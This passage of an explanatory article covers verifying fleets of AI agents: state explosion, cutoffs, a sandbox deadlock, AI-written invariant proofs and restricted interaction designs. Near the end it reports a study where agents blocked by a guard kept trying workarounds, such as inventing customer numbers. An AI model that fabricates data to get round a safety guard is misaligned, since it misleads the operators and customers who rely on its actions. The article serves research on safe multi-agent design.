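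But a finite check can take too much computation to finish. For the tasks in Xia and colleagues' benchmark that use only locks, the number of states rose from 525 with three agents and three locks to 2.1 million with seven of each, or about eightfold for each additional agent and lock. At this rate, twenty of each would produce about 10¹⁸ states. If the agents are identical, counting how many are in each state greatly reduces the total, but not always enough. A thousand agents with ten states each have 10¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of local states, and counting still leaves about 2.9 × 10²¹.

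For some questions, no algorithm can avoid this growth. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) measures complexity against the length of the system's description. Engineers give such a description to tools like MCMAS, and one with n true-or-false variables may stand for 2ⁿ global states. The paper studies whether a group of agents can force an outcome if each agent sees only part of the system and remembers nothing else. Every problem that can be solved in exponential time reduces to this one, so no algorithm can solve this problem in polynomial time.

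A proof for every size can therefore be the easiest way to cover a known maximum, as it was for the tunnel with eighty trains. The system must also stay within that maximum when it runs, and a limit that exists only in the deployer's plans doesn't ensure this. For example, when agent teams are switched on in Claude Code, a team can form even if the user didn't ask for one.

### If the fleet passes tests at moderate size

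A system that runs eight agents for a week without failing may still fail with eighty. Suppose the agents share ten sandboxes, which are isolated machines for running code. Each agent takes one sandbox to build its program, takes a second to test it, and then returns both. Nine agents can never all get stuck, because if all of them were waiting for a sandbox, each would hold at most one, leaving at least one of the ten free. But ten agents can each take one sandbox and then wait forever for a second.

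An exhaustive check of systems with up to nine agents would miss this failure. The backward search for counting systems finds it without trying any sizes. It starts from the states in which at least ten agents each hold one sandbox.

Kouvaros gives testers some support by arguing that many real systems have cutoffs, and that those without one often contain impractical cycles whose number of repetitions depends on the exact number of agents. But a tester who knows that a cutoff exists may still not know how large it is. For the sandboxes, it depends on the size of the pool, so it may be larger than the number of agents an engineer finds convenient to test.

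Even at a justified cutoff, passing ordinary tests proves nothing about larger numbers of agents, because the cutoff theorems assume that a model checker has covered every possible order of events. In Khan's trials with GPT-4o, agents acted on outdated data in 1% of sessions for one kind of work, 35% for another and 100% for a third. Khan designed the first and third to be extreme cases, but they show how much a test result can depend on the work the testers choose.

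### If AI writes the proofs

AI systems can now write proofs that a computer checks, including proofs for every number of agents. Like the proofs for agents with memory, most of these need an invariant that no step can break. The condition "no two agents hold the task" isn't such an invariant by itself, because it allows a state in which one agent holds the task while the list shows it as pending, and a second agent can then claim it. This state never occurs, but the proof has to rule it out, for example by adding to the invariant that an agent can hold the task only while the list shows it as in progress.

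Cao, Wei and colleagues automate the search for such conditions in *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (2026). Their program, IC3Syn, looks for a state from which one step leads to a violation and asks a language model for a condition that excludes that state. Model checkers test each proposal on small instances, and the process repeats until no such states are left. The result might still fail for larger systems, so language-model agents write most of a proof that it holds for every size, and the proof checker TLAPS verifies the proof.

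With Claude Opus 4.6, IC3Syn solved all 29 protocols that Cao and colleagues tried. The hardest was based on the protocol that keeps copies of a MongoDB database consistent. IC3Syn took 75 minutes to find a suitable invariant for it, and the proof has more than 3,000 lines, none written directly by a person. When Cao and colleagues asked Claude for the whole invariant at once, it solved 23 of the 29. It failed 44 times on one version of two-phase commit, in which several computers decide together whether to carry out a transaction. IC3Syn solved that version in less than three minutes with two calls to Claude. With a weaker model, Gemini 3 Flash, IC3Syn still solved 27 protocols.

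Several of these protocols depend on majority votes, which Kouvaros's synchronous model can't express. So AI-written proofs can cover systems outside the classes we have algorithms for, and each proof takes much less work. The undecidability theorem still applies to an AI prover, as it does to any other algorithm. A better prover returns "no answer" less often, perhaps very rarely for protocols that people actually design. But if it finds no proof, the protocol may still be correct, and no general formula gives a time after which it is safe to stop looking.

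The proof checker also doesn't test whether the proof's premises are true. If the deployed agents share a file that the model leaves out, the proof may not apply to them, however long it is.

### Restricting the interaction

Engineers can choose how the agents interact, so they can design a fleet for which an algorithm always gives an answer. The table lists some of the options.

| Common feature | Restricted version | What becomes easier | What the agents lose |
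|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited mailboxes | A short list of message types and queues of limited length | A finite template can describe the messages | Senders may have to wait, and the protocol can't depend on free text |
| A step that requires every agent to be idle | A step that a fixed number of reports triggers | Without this zero test, safety is decidable | Late results may be left out |
| Announcements to all agents at once | Messages to one agent at a time | Liveness of single agents is decidable | Some agents act before the news reaches them |

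The second row has an exception. Even with such a step, safety is decidable if any agent may leave at any moment, as in open systems. This applies to fleets in which agents can crash or the user can stop them, as long as the messages also have a finite description.

Another option is to allow only protocols that are correct by construction. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, present ZipperGen, in which an engineer writes one workflow for the whole team and the software derives a program for each agent. At each branch or loop, one agent makes the decision and informs the other agents involved. Calls to language models are treated as black boxes that may return anything of the right type. The proof assistant Lean has checked the theorem that no well-typed workflow can deadlock, however many agents it names. Each agent's program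 grows at most in proportion to the length of the workflow times the number of agents, and no search through states is needed.

The guarantee also covers workflows that a language model writes while the system is running. In a small experiment, GPT-4.1 wrote ten workflows for an arithmetic problem. All ten passed the checks on the first attempt and ran to the end, but four returned the wrong number. For the guarantee to hold, the agents have to exchange additional control messages, and no agent can join a workflow that doesn't name it. Bollig and colleagues also assume that every loop ends, and leave for future work the problem of calls that never return.

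How much a restriction hinders agents depends on what it restricts. In Xia and colleagues' experiment, the monitor made agents more successful, whereas the mediator reduced deadlocks further but left agents unable to adapt when one of their tools failed. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service tasks in which a guard blocked up to 94% of forbidden actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly, because they kept trying workarounds, such as inventing customer numbers. The exact figures come from a single study of two fairly small models, so they may not apply elsewhere.

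Requiring each agent to take both sandboxes at once is enough to prevent the deadlock in a fleet of any size, because no agent ever holds one sandbox while waiting for another. But then only five agents can build their programs at the same time, instead of ten.
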